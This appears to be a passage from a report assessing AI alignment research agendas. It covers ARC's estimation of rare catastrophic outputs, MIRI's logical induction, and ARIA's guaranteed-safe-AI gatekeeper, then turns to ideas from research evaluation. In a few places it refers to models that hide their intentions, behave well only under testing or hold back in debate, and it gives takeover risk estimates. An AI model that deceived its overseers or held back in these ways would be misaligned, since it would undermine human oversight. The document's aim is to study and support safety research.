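Several alignment agendas mainly produce theorems and algorithms, and their intended outcomes are far from any present system. One belongs to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that mostly does theory. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large neural network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible, so it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to read the explanation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked for years on another agenda, called agent foundations, and a group of computer scientists has proposed a third, "guaranteed safe AI". The verdicts on these agendas again rest on public documents alone.

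### Estimating instead of sampling

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes ARC's larger goal as designing AI systems that are "trying to do what their operators want". Since 2025, ARC has concentrated on the narrower goal of predicting a network's behavior more accurately than is possible by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. The worst outputs may be so rare that random inputs never produce one.

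ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a post from late 2025, gives a toy example. A developer has a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is:

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

It would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model to see one catastrophe, but measuring the three conditions separately would take at least about 3 million. With a million runs for each condition, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one condition never occurs, which would make the estimated probability of a catastrophe zero. With 100 million runs for each, the measured frequencies would typically be off by about 10 per cent, which is good enough.

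A shared cause would make this estimate badly wrong, as it did with the five safety tests in the discussion of Bowkis and colleagues. If one input in a billion meets all three conditions because of a shared cause, the true probability is at least a billion times higher than the estimate, but the three separate frequencies barely change. The developer therefore has to look for a shared cause in the network's structure.

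ARC called this kind of argument a heuristic explanation, and now prefers the term "mechanistic estimate". It estimates a quantity from the structure of a computation, using unproved assumptions such as independence, and can be corrected when someone points out structure that the assumptions missed. The rule is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network has 1,024 possible inputs, the explanation so far suggests an average output of zero, and the first 100 inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an average of about 1, but a mechanistic estimator would count only what it had checked and give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it had an explanation of why the other inputs should behave the same way. This is reasonable for a network that may behave well only in tests, though it looks perverse for an ordinary one.

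ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling when given a short explanation of the particular network. In the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, the estimator's average squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves. The first version allowed the explanation to simply contain the answer. To prevent this, ARC required the estimator to handle questions picked at random.

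The principle still has two gaps. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so people could disagree about whether a given algorithm qualifies, and an explanation may exist that no one can find. A stronger version of the conjecture therefore adds an algorithm that builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC would consider doubling the total compute well worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe.

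The principle made ARC's work much easier to assess. ARC admits that it previously had "no particular benchmark" for judging its progress. Now anyone can check whether an estimator's error is smaller than that of sampling.

### Tests on small and random networks

The first substantial test produced results unfavorable to the kind of method ARC hoped for. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often three small language models, with one, two and four layers, would produce a particular word or word fragment. The researchers used about 4.3 billion runs on each type of input to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these outputs to appear even once under ordinary sampling.

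One family of methods searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected for the bias this introduced. The other recorded the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to unobserved activity. One version of the second approach split each recording into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Every first part could then be combined with every second part, which turned 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

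Both families of methods beat ordinary sampling, and searching beat extrapolation. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because searching is no use when nobody can find any input that triggers the behaviour, as might happen with a model that hides its intentions. That is a fair reason to continue, but no result on these small models could have overturned it, since the searches there succeeded.

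ARC got a much better result in 2026 by switching to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of network, with random, untrained weights. The task was to estimate a network's average output over random inputs without running it.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose it receives a signal that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, which can be worked out on paper. Averaging its outputs over ten thousand random inputs would estimate the same figure with a typical error of about 0.006. For a whole network, the algorithm starts with a statistical summary of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes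 it. The summary contains each neuron's mean and how neurons vary together in pairs, then in groups of three or four. Including larger groups makes the estimate more accurate but takes longer to compute.

The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and under some technical conditions, their best algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the advantage was around 1,000-fold with two hidden layers and 10- to 100-fold with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling because nobody had optimised them for hardware.

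The results on rare events matter most for safety. The algorithm estimated probabilities of roughly two in a million with an error of under 30 per cent, using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Sampling with the same amount of computation would nearly always have returned an estimate of zero. The algorithm outperformed every alternative the researchers tried until the probabilities were almost 100 times smaller.

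All this holds only for random networks, which do nothing useful. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, gives some idea of how much harder larger networks are to explain. One set learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC's researchers used the weights of a 10-parameter network to work out why it is wrong only about once in 13,000 tries. They more or less understand one with 32 parameters. Despite a lot of effort, they could explain only some of the neurons in one with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger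 than the 432-parameter network.

ARC has turned this failure into a public challenge to estimate the 432-parameter network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. A method must succeed on average over altered copies of the network, so nobody can win with a lucky guess. The challenge is close to the falsifiable logic model that Epstein and Klerman recommend, but it has no deadline.

### A contest that could embarrass its organisers

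ARC also invited outsiders to try to beat its algorithms on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes for the most accurate estimates within a fixed amount of computation. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods to avoid it. This is a clear prediction, and it will be wrong if a sampling method wins.

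To compare kinds of method, an evaluator should use the scores and ignore the discretionary prizes. According to ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the organisers award $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second at their own discretion, and they are less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling. This is a sensible way to collect ideas, but the awards are weak evidence of which kind of method works better.

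The choice of networks also affects how surprising a win for mechanistic methods would be. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says the networks are 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep in the first phase, and 1,024 wide and 16 deep in the second, which closes on 17 October 2026. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their algorithm's error depends on depth divided by width. That ratio is 1/8 in the first phase and 1/64 in the second, the same as for the four-layer networks on which their algorithm already did well. A win in the second phase would therefore be less surprising than one in the first.

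### From a good estimate to a safer system

ARC's plan has several parts besides the estimator. Researchers would watch a model as it trains, record the structure that appears, use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, gives an unusually frank assessment of how far each part has come.

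| Part of the plan | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Good for wide, shallow, random ones |
| Finding structure during training and using it | No non-trivial case fully understood |
| Handling realistic inputs, such as users' questions | A set of defined technical problems, with little work on them yet |
| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | The most neglected part |
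| Noticing when a good result has the wrong cause (optional) | No precise conjecture yet |

Only the first row has a record of measured success. The second is the inductive step, where continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag" even according to the same account. The fourth would remain a problem even if all the mathematics worked, because a perfect estimate of the wrong quantity would not make a model safe.

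In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He estimates a 10 per cent chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He suggests that the next few years of work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

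Such a small reduction could still be worth far more than it costs, but no evaluation will ever detect it, because we will observe only one future, and a world without a takeover would be consistent with either level of risk. Christiano also calls the work a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and thinks there is a significant chance that, if it fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. A funder can hold him to this more easily, though his post doesn't specify what observation would count as failure. On its website, ARC says only that it will work on such problems until it becomes more pessimistic about them or grows enough to branch out. Setting a deadline for the 432-parameter challenge would provide a better stopping rule.

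A commenter on the online forum version of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* wanted a less ambitious agenda that would test and improve the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse a model. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique it had received since starting work on heuristic explanations. The smaller agenda would be easier to evaluate, because other interpretability researchers could use its results immediately. But it might give up the reason for doing the work, since Christiano presents ARC as a backup in case less ambitious methods fail.

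For now, the people who use ARC's findings are mostly other researchers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method as a baseline in its experiments on trained language models. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the work on random networks, so at least one funder has to decide whether to continue its support. An AI developer could use the finished method, but can do little with a theorem about untrained networks. ARC's agenda is therefore ready for a fairly strict evaluation of its intermediate results, but its effect on the safety of advanced AI can't be measured.

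### Logical induction and MIRI's change of course

MIRI's older agenda, agent foundations, shows that success at the intermediate stage may predict little about the final outcome. The institute wanted the creation of smarter-than-human AI to turn out well, but its researchers thought that nobody understood reasoning and decision-making well enough to say what a safe design would look like. They tried to fill this gap, for instance by asking how an agent should reason about a world that includes the agent itself. They hoped that clearer concepts would lead to designs whose behaviour engineers could predict before switching them on.

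One of the problems was how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. But a sensible person betting on whether a very distant decimal digit of pi is a 7 would give it a 10 per cent chance, even though the answer is already fixed.

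Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treated such probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose the market prices every claim that a particular distant digit is a 7 at 50 cents. A trader who sells one share in each claim receives 50 cents per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 40 cents per share. The logical induction criterion rules out such markets. It requires, roughly, that no trading strategy computable in a reasonable time can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

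The paper proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. It also showed that many other desirable properties follow from the criterion, such as the probabilities converging over time and becoming consistent with one another in the limit. This is hard to fault as an intermediate output, because the criterion is exact and any competent mathematician can check the proof. The researchers chose the criterion themselves, but it would be odd to criticize them for that when it implies so many properties that others had wanted.

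Its contribution to safer AI is much less clear. The guarantees concern the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The result may have helped other theorists think more clearly. ARC, for instance, also describes uncertainty about mathematical facts in terms of the odds that a gambler with limited computing power would accept. But nobody had written down how many more such results a safe design would need, or how long they would take. If it needed ten more and each took two years, the agenda would finish around 2036.

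MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by chief executive Malo Bourgon, set out the institute's new priorities, with policy first, public communication second and technical research third. MIRI had concluded that alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed quickly enough to prevent a catastrophe, and that governments would have to stop or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its agent foundations researchers left later that year to continue their work independently.

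The logical induction theorem still holds, but the agenda ran into a problem of time, which is a matter for plausibility analysis. An assessor in 2016 could have asked MIRI how its expected rate of progress compared with its own forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive. The answer would have been a guess, but the institute could have checked it every year or two. Research programs with long lags need such checks more than most, because good papers can keep appearing long after the schedule has become hopeless.

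### Guaranteed safe AI

A third agenda tries to borrow methods engineers use for aircraft software and computer chips. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees, which they think require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does. Other people can check the proof without trusting the AI or even understanding how it works.

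For an AI that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how food, exercise and insulin change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below a dangerous level, and the verifier might prove that the chance of it doing so is under one in a million per day. An evaluator could check all three parts today, at least for a simple controller.

However, the proof's guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the model leaves out something important, such as an interaction with another drug, and that an affected patient then faces a daily risk of 10 per cent. The real risk is about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times the guaranteed figure. Correcting this would take evidence about patients rather than a better proof.

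The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another AI's actions against a world model and a specification before allowing them. One group of researchers would develop a mathematical language for writing the models, along with software to check the proofs. Another would train AI to write models and find proofs, since people would take far too long. Others would try the approach in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials, partly to show that a system with guarantees could also save money.

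These are good milestones by the standards of alignment research. Whether a proof checker accepts a false proof has a definite answer, and a grid operator can compare costs and failures with those of the existing controls. The operator would also have an obvious use for the result, whatever happens with more powerful AI. Getting from these milestones to the larger goal is much harder. A grid has known equipment and fairly clear rules about what must not happen, but nobody has a world model or a specification for an AI that advises governments or does biological research.

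Andrew Dickson made this objection at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that the physical world is too complex for anyone to model it, or measure its present state, accurately enough to rule out the threats people worry about most. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a reliable model of the human body. He doubted that AI would improve such models greatly before it became dangerous. He also pointed out that a proof about a machine gives no assurance if someone has tampered with the machine, so people would still have to inspect the hardware.

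Nora Ammann, who worked on the ARIA programme, answered Dickson and other critics in 2025. She argued that the approach never depended on a perfect model of the world. Engineers already rely on approximate models of bridges and aircraft, and they add safety margins for what the models leave out. A world model can likewise include a range of possibilities instead of one prediction. People could also begin with narrow uses in well-understood environments. An AI that is only allowed to choose between a few settings on a power grid needs a much smaller model than one that can do anything on the internet.

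The reply works for narrow systems, and it makes the agenda easier to evaluate, because engineers can test a model of a power grid against the real grid. It is a weaker answer to Dickson's objection to guarantees about general-purpose AI. Engineers know what margins a bridge needs largely because earlier bridges fell down. For a system more capable than its designers, there are no earlier failures to show how wide the margin has to be, and a wide enough margin might forbid nearly everything useful. A funder could therefore reasonably pay for the gatekeeper on a power grid and ask for results within a few years. Success would make the grid safer, but it would tell the funder very little about whether the same method could contain a much more powerful AI.

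## What a failed assessment shows: a badly specified agenda or an immature one

Nobody knows how many deceptive models an inspection of their internals would miss, and nobody at MIRI had written down how many more theorems a safe design would need. An assessor who finds a gap like this can tell the funder not to pay for an impact evaluation yet, but she can't judge from the gap alone whether the research deserves more money. The researchers may be confused about what they are trying to do, or their subject may be so new that nobody could give a better answer. A funder would want to treat these cases very differently, but the documents can look much the same in both.

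### Confusion or youth

On a strict reading, researchers who cannot say what success would look like do not know what they are doing. They choose between experiments every week, and to choose sensibly they need some idea of which result would help more, which they could write down. Without one, they are following habit or fashion. They may also prefer a vague goal because no one can show that they missed it.

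Vague goals can make a program's evaluation unusable. Davies's review for DFID cites a 2012 complaint by an evaluator named Ruben that two thirds of the evaluations of Dutch private-sector aid programs were unusable. Ruben's reasons included objectives that were too broad, missing baselines and program theories too general to test.

Programs don't necessarily become clearer as they grow, either. England's health service has a national program to prevent diabetes. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021), the UK Medical Research Council's current guidance, cites an analysis of documents from NHS England and four organisations that provide the program. The analysts found no explicit theory or logic model, so they could not tell why the program had the components it did.

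A failed assessment can be read patiently, as a sign that the field is new and its researchers have to work for a while before they learn what to aim for. They can often see that one result is more interesting than another but can't yet say what it is for. A funder who insists on a target at this stage will get one that is easy to measure, and researchers may then spend years improving their results on it. Something like this happened with reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders. A target also commits researchers to the current view of the subject, which is probably wrong in a young field.

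### Electricity before Franklin

The best-known support for patience comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's account, a field matures when it acquires a paradigm, an achievement impressive enough to win a lasting group of followers and open enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Optics had no paradigm before Newton. Several schools disagreed about what light was, each writer started again from the foundations, and each school emphasised the observations its own theory explained best. Kuhn insists that these people were scientists, though he thinks the net result was "something less than science".

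Research on electricity went through a similar period in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group thought attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing were the basic phenomena. They treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Almost none of the early accounts mention that chaff drawn to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, because nobody thought this had anything to do with electricity.

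If a funder in 1730 had asked this group to propose an indicator, the group would probably have suggested the strength of attraction, and anyone studying conduction would have scored nothing. But a different group, interested in conduction, thought of electricity as a fluid and tried to bottle it. The result in the early 1740s was the Leyden jar, a device for storing electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar was the most effective argument for his theory, which became the field's first paradigm. Electricians then had a much better idea of which experiments were worth doing.

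This history is a good argument against early targets for a whole field, but it gives less support to a vague agenda. The people who tried to bottle electricity disagreed with their rivals, but their belief was specific enough to suggest building something. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that truth emerges "more readily from error than from confusion". He thinks people who collected facts with no theory to guide them mostly produced a morass. So an assessor should not fault an alignment agenda for disagreeing with the others about what matters, but she can expect its researchers to say what their own theory predicts.

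Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected to Kuhn's picture of maturity in Lakatos and Musgrave's 1970 collection *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. He argued that people who work patiently within one theory and people who criticise it from outside are active all the time, not in alternating periods of agreement and competition. If he is right, a lack of consensus does not show that a field is young, and a funder who waits for consensus may never get it.

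Kuhn's choice of examples is a bigger problem for a funder. He wrote about electricity, optics and chemistry because they became sciences, but a funder in 1730 could not have known which confused fields would do so. A funder also can't rely on signs of an established profession, such as specialist journals and societies. Kuhn observes that these usually appear when a science gets its first paradigm, but he makes an exception for fields such as medicine that exist to serve an outside need. Alignment research also serves an outside need, so it could have plenty of conferences and grants without a paradigm.

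### Judging an agenda by how it changes

Imre Lakatos wanted to judge a research programme by its record over time. Supporters of every programme encounter results that don't fit their theory, and they adjust it. Lakatos called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known results.

Suppose a group builds a lie detector for AI models, and it fails on a new model. The group says the detector was trained only on short conversations. It predicts that training on longer ones will fix the detector and also help it catch lies told over several days of work, which nobody has tried before. If both predictions are right, the agenda is progressing, even though the detector failed. But if the group says only that the new model was unusual, and says the same about the next two, the agenda is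 degenerating.

This is more useful to a funder than Kuhn's account because she can apply it to a single agenda without waiting for the field to agree on anything. It also addresses the worry about early targets, since researchers may change their goal as often as they like, as long as each change commits them to a claim that could turn out to be false.

Feyerabend objects that Lakatos never says how long to wait before giving up on a programme. A programme that seems to be degenerating may be at the start of a long advance, so the standard has no force without a time limit. But once someone sets a limit, Feyerabend asks, "why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos had made a similar complaint about critics who reject a theory as soon as it meets a difficulty.

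I think the objection is a bigger problem for a theory of rationality than for a funding decision. A funder has to decide when the grant ends, whatever philosophers conclude about rationality. Ending the grant does not refute the theory behind the agenda, and someone else may pay for the work later. Still, Feyerabend is right that the date will be somewhat arbitrary, and some good agendas will lose their funding a year too soon.

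Michael Quinn Patton, an American evaluator, proposed developmental evaluation as another way to deal with unsettled goals. The evaluator joins a team that is still deciding what to do and gives it feedback in real time, so the team does not need a fixed goal before the evaluation starts. On an alignment agenda, the evaluator might attend the weekly meetings, ask what question each experiment is meant to answer, and point out when a result has not changed anyone's plans.

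An evaluator who has helped shape the work is no longer a neutral judge of it, and a team that can always revise its goal can never fail. A written record would help with both problems. Before each change of direction, the team would write down what it expects to see and by when, and an outsider would read the record once a year. For health programs, Skivington and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers agree at the start of each phase how far they may alter the program, and report their reasons for any change.

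### Refine or abandon

The same choice arises after a trial. In the usual model, only programs that pass a rigorous impact evaluation go on to wider use. Epstein and Klerman (2016), in *On the “When” of Social Experiments*, call the results disappointing because few programs pass. A program's good reputation is a poor predictor of whether it will pass. An article in Vital City, a New York policy journal, describes a Camden program that gave intensive help to the patients who used health care most. Atul Gawande had profiled it in *The New Yorker* before a trial disappointed its supporters. South Carolina's expansion of Nurse-Family Partnership also disappointed, although Nurse-Family Partnership is near the top of almost every list of "evidence-based" programs.

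The two researchers had earlier suggested checking a program against numerical targets before a trial. In a later paper, they consider whether to refine or abandon a program that misses its own targets. They compare several views with the experience that the Social Innovation Fund, a US federal grant fund, had with one of its grantees. They present the choice as a tension, and it is hard to see how one rule could suit every program.

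Refinement makes most sense when somebody knows which step failed and how it might be fixed. Skivington and colleagues give the example of an online planner to help people with diabetes exercise. It was so hard to use that people got the wrong advice from it. The researchers interviewed and watched users, then revised the planner several times until it was more accurate. If they had dropped it after the first version, they would have lost a reasonable idea because of a bad screen layout.

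Abandoning a program makes more sense when the staff have already tried and failed to repair the same step, or when even a perfect repair would not produce a worthwhile effect. Repeated revision and testing also makes a false positive more likely. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a program that does nothing has about a 2.5 per cent chance of a favourable result in any one trial. If its supporters revise it after each trial and it still does nothing, the chance of at least one favourable result in five trials is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12 per cent. If the fifth trial is favourable, a funder who hears only about that one would think the revisions had worked.

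The test itself may also need repair. *Theory of change model development guidance*, from the EEF, an English charity that funds trials in schools, warns that faulty methods can make a working program look useless or a useless one look effective. Alignment researchers have this problem whenever a model recognises that it is being tested. Abandoning an agenda because of an unreliable score would be as bad a mistake as keeping one for the same reason.

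### The Medical Research Council's stages

The Medical Research Council's framework allows for programs that are not ready for evaluation. It divides research into four phases: developing or identifying a program, testing whether the program and its evaluation are feasible, evaluating it, and putting it into wider use. Researchers may start with any phase. After each one, they decide whether to proceed, repeat the phase, return to an earlier one or stop. If important uncertainties remain, Skivington and colleagues prefer repeating the phase to moving on automatically.

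They recommend considering an evaluability assessment before the feasibility study, which then tests the resulting evaluation plan against criteria the researchers set beforehand, such as how many people they can recruit and how many stay to the end.

Failing an evaluability assessment is much more worrying after years of operation than during development, when the failure shows a program's designers what to work on. Davies reports an argument from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development that an assessment just before the final evaluation comes too late, because by then nobody can change what happened. Researchers pursuing an alignment agenda should therefore state which phase it is in. A group is inconsistent about its phase if it asks for patience because its work is exploratory but tells journalists that its method will make AI safe.

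The framework is less helpful on when to stop. Stopping is always an option, but nothing limits how often a team may return to development, so Feyerabend's question applies here too. Skivington and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring of the guidance's use and evaluation of its effects have been lacking. Nobody can say from experience how often teams that returned to an earlier phase eventually produced something useful.

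### Four kinds of failure

An assessor can learn more by identifying exactly what is missing. Some common gaps are easier to fix than others, so what an unfixed gap means depends on how easy it is to fix.

| What is wrong | Repair | Main cost | If nothing has changed by the next assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Start keeping records | Staff time, and a wait for results | Poor management, whatever the merits of the idea |
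| Missing instrument | Develop a valid measure | Often years of research, with no guarantee | Possibly just a hard problem |
| Unstated link | Write down the missing step | Days or weeks | The researchers probably do not have one |
| Contradictory goal | Choose between the aims | Losing some supporters | Nobody has the authority or the wish to choose |

Of the reasons an agenda can fail the assessment, missing data is the weakest evidence that the researchers don't understand their work. A team may have a clear theory but no records of its failed experiments. It can start keeping records immediately, although it cannot recover the data it has already lost. The assessor should check the records after a year, because a team can easily promise to collect data and then not do it.

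Failing an assessment is most excusable when no suitable instrument exists to measure a program's effects. This can happen to a sensible program such as Jigsaw Live Chat, an Irish service that offers young people a single online conversation. According to Tibbs and colleagues, many evaluations of such services use questionnaires on depression or anxiety that measure fairly stable traits and need several weeks between tests. A chat of 45 to 50 minutes could hardly change those traits. In one study of a similar service, most young people did not report feeling more hopeful or less depressed afterwards, but they found the conversation helpful. Tibbs and colleagues therefore worked out what the service could plausibly change, such as immediate distress, and proposed indicators to measure it.

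Debate between AI systems also lacks an instrument, and this one is harder to build because nobody can reliably tell whether a model is holding back. The Irish team could begin with questions that people know how to ask, while alignment researchers may first have to discover how to detect holding back. An assessor should still ask whether anyone is working on the instrument and what they would accept as a sign that it works. Immaturity is a weaker excuse if an agenda depends on an instrument that nobody is trying to build.

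An unstated link is the most informative failure because it is easy to repair. The analysts of the diabetes program worked from documents, so someone in the health service may have known why each component was there. EEF addresses this by holding a workshop before the evaluation, where evaluators and the people who deliver the program refine the logic model together. An alignment group could do the same in a few days. If its members can lay out the steps from their results to a safer system, they had only failed to write them down. If they try seriously and still cannot, the link itself is missing. Agent foundations seems to have been closer to the second case, since it had no list of the results it still needed.

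Davies gives some ordinary reasons why written designs have gaps. A project may go ahead for political reasons despite technical doubts, or its design may be rushed at the end because it has taken too long. Expectations of evaluation also keep rising, so a program may fail by a standard that nobody applied when it began. None of these reasons involves confusion or the age of the field, and the assessor can often check whether they apply with a phone call.

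Fixing contradictory goals takes little money, but a program may lose supporters by doing it. If the town council dropped the aim of getting more children to cycle, the head teachers might withdraw from the lessons. Interpretability researchers who disagree about using their tools in training can work together for now, but a funder will eventually have to say which use she is paying for. More years of research won't settle that choice, so a contradiction that remains after several assessments is a bad sign even in a young field.

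An agenda can fail two assessments and still have improved between them, so the assessor should compare the researchers' answers from each as well as the verdicts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained why it was changing its aims, which is a good sign, but it would be a bad sign if researchers brought a new aim to every assessment without saying what happened to the last one.

### What a second failure adds

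An invented example shows how much an assessor can learn by assessing each agenda twice. Suppose that of 1,000 research agendas, 300 are badly specified and 700 are sound but young. A badly specified agenda fails an assessment 90 per cent of the time. A sound young one fails 70 per cent of the time because it has not yet developed its measures. Two years later, the sound agendas have matured and fail only 30 per cent of the time, while the badly specified ones still fail 90 per cent of the time.

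| | Badly specified | Sound | Share badly specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agendas | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Failed once | 270 | 490 | 36% |
| Failed twice | 243 | 147 | 62% |

One failure is only weak evidence that an agenda is badly specified, because nearly all agendas fail the first assessment. A second failure is much stronger evidence, because a sound agenda should pass by then. Passing the first assessment would also have been informative. Only 30 badly specified agendas and 210 sound ones do so, which means 12.5 per cent of those that pass are badly specified.

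The figure of 62 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Share badly specified after two failures |
|---|---|
| No change | 62% |
| 10% of agendas are badly specified at the start | 30% |
| 50% are badly specified at the start | 79% |
| Sound agendas do not mature and still fail 70% of the time | 41% |
| Sound agendas that failed once are slow, and half of them fail again | 50% |
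| Badly specified agendas learn to write better documents, and half of them pass | 48% |

The calculation depends heavily on how fast sound agendas mature, which nobody knows for alignment research. If two years is too short for a theoretical agenda to develop its measures, a second failure adds almost as little evidence as the first. The calculation also assumes that the two failures are independent for each type of agenda. If both assessments used the same unsuitable checklist, the second may only repeat the first one's mistake, and the assessor should stay close to 36 per cent.

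Even at 62 per cent, the funder may still be right to continue, because there is a 38 per cent chance that the agenda is sound. If two more years cost £1 million and a sound agenda would be worth £4 million to her, the expected benefit is about £1.5 million, so she should continue. But if she can fund only one agenda, an untested one with a 70 per cent chance of being sound is a better choice, other things being equal.

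She may not have to wait two years for better information. Suppose that after the first failure she asks each group to write down the missing step in its theory within a month. Perhaps 80 per cent of the groups with badly specified agendas can't do it, compared with 20 per cent of those with sound ones. Then the step is still missing from 216 of the 270 badly specified agendas and 98 of the 490 sound ones. Badly specified agendas make up 69 per cent of those still missing the step and 12 per cent of the rest.

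On these figures, asking the groups to write for a month separates them better than waiting two years. The percentages are guesses, but the reasoning behind them is fairly solid. Sound researchers may need years to build an instrument, but they should be able to explain much sooner why they want it. The request is less useful if the groups can get a plausible answer from a consultant or a chatbot, so the assessor should discuss the answer with the researchers in person.

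### When there may be little time

Waiting does little harm only if there is plenty of time left. In 2026, forecasts of when AI will match human experts at most intellectual work still ranged from a few years to several decades. Suppose AI reaches that level in either 2029 or 2050, and a funder who drops an agenda needs a year to find and equip another team.

If powerful AI arrives in 2029, the new team has two useful years if she switches in 2026, but none if she first waits two years for a second assessment. If powerful AI arrives in 2050, switching now would give the team 23 years and waiting would give it 21, so waiting would use up less than a tenth of the available time. Ending a sound agenda too early would then be the worse mistake, because the agenda might have produced results for two decades.

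Short timelines also make the distinction between confused and immature agendas less important. Even a sound agenda is no use if it needs ten more years and the system it is meant for arrives in three. The strict and patient readings then lead to the same decision, though for different reasons. MIRI, for instance, changed course because it lacked time, not because it thought its mathematics was mistaken.

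Automated research could help agendas mature faster, but probably not all equally. AI agents can test many methods quickly when they can use a score to see which ones work. They can do much less for an agenda that has no valid score yet, unless they also help to invent one. So if automation goes well, agendas without a valid score may fall further behind those that already have one.

A funder who does not know which forecast to believe can start with the checks that are worth doing whether powerful AI arrives in 2029 or 2050. She can ask for the missing link, or ask a divided group which of its aims comes first, and each of these takes a month. Forecasts matter more when an instrument is missing. The researchers should estimate when they could have one, and the funder can compare that date with her own view of how much time is left.

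If the researchers say eight years, a funder would be betting on the later date, but she may still want to put part of her budget there. It helps when researchers state the odds themselves, as Paul Christiano did for ARC. A funder who expects powerful AI much sooner than Christiano does should lower his figure before deciding, and one who expects it later can raise it.
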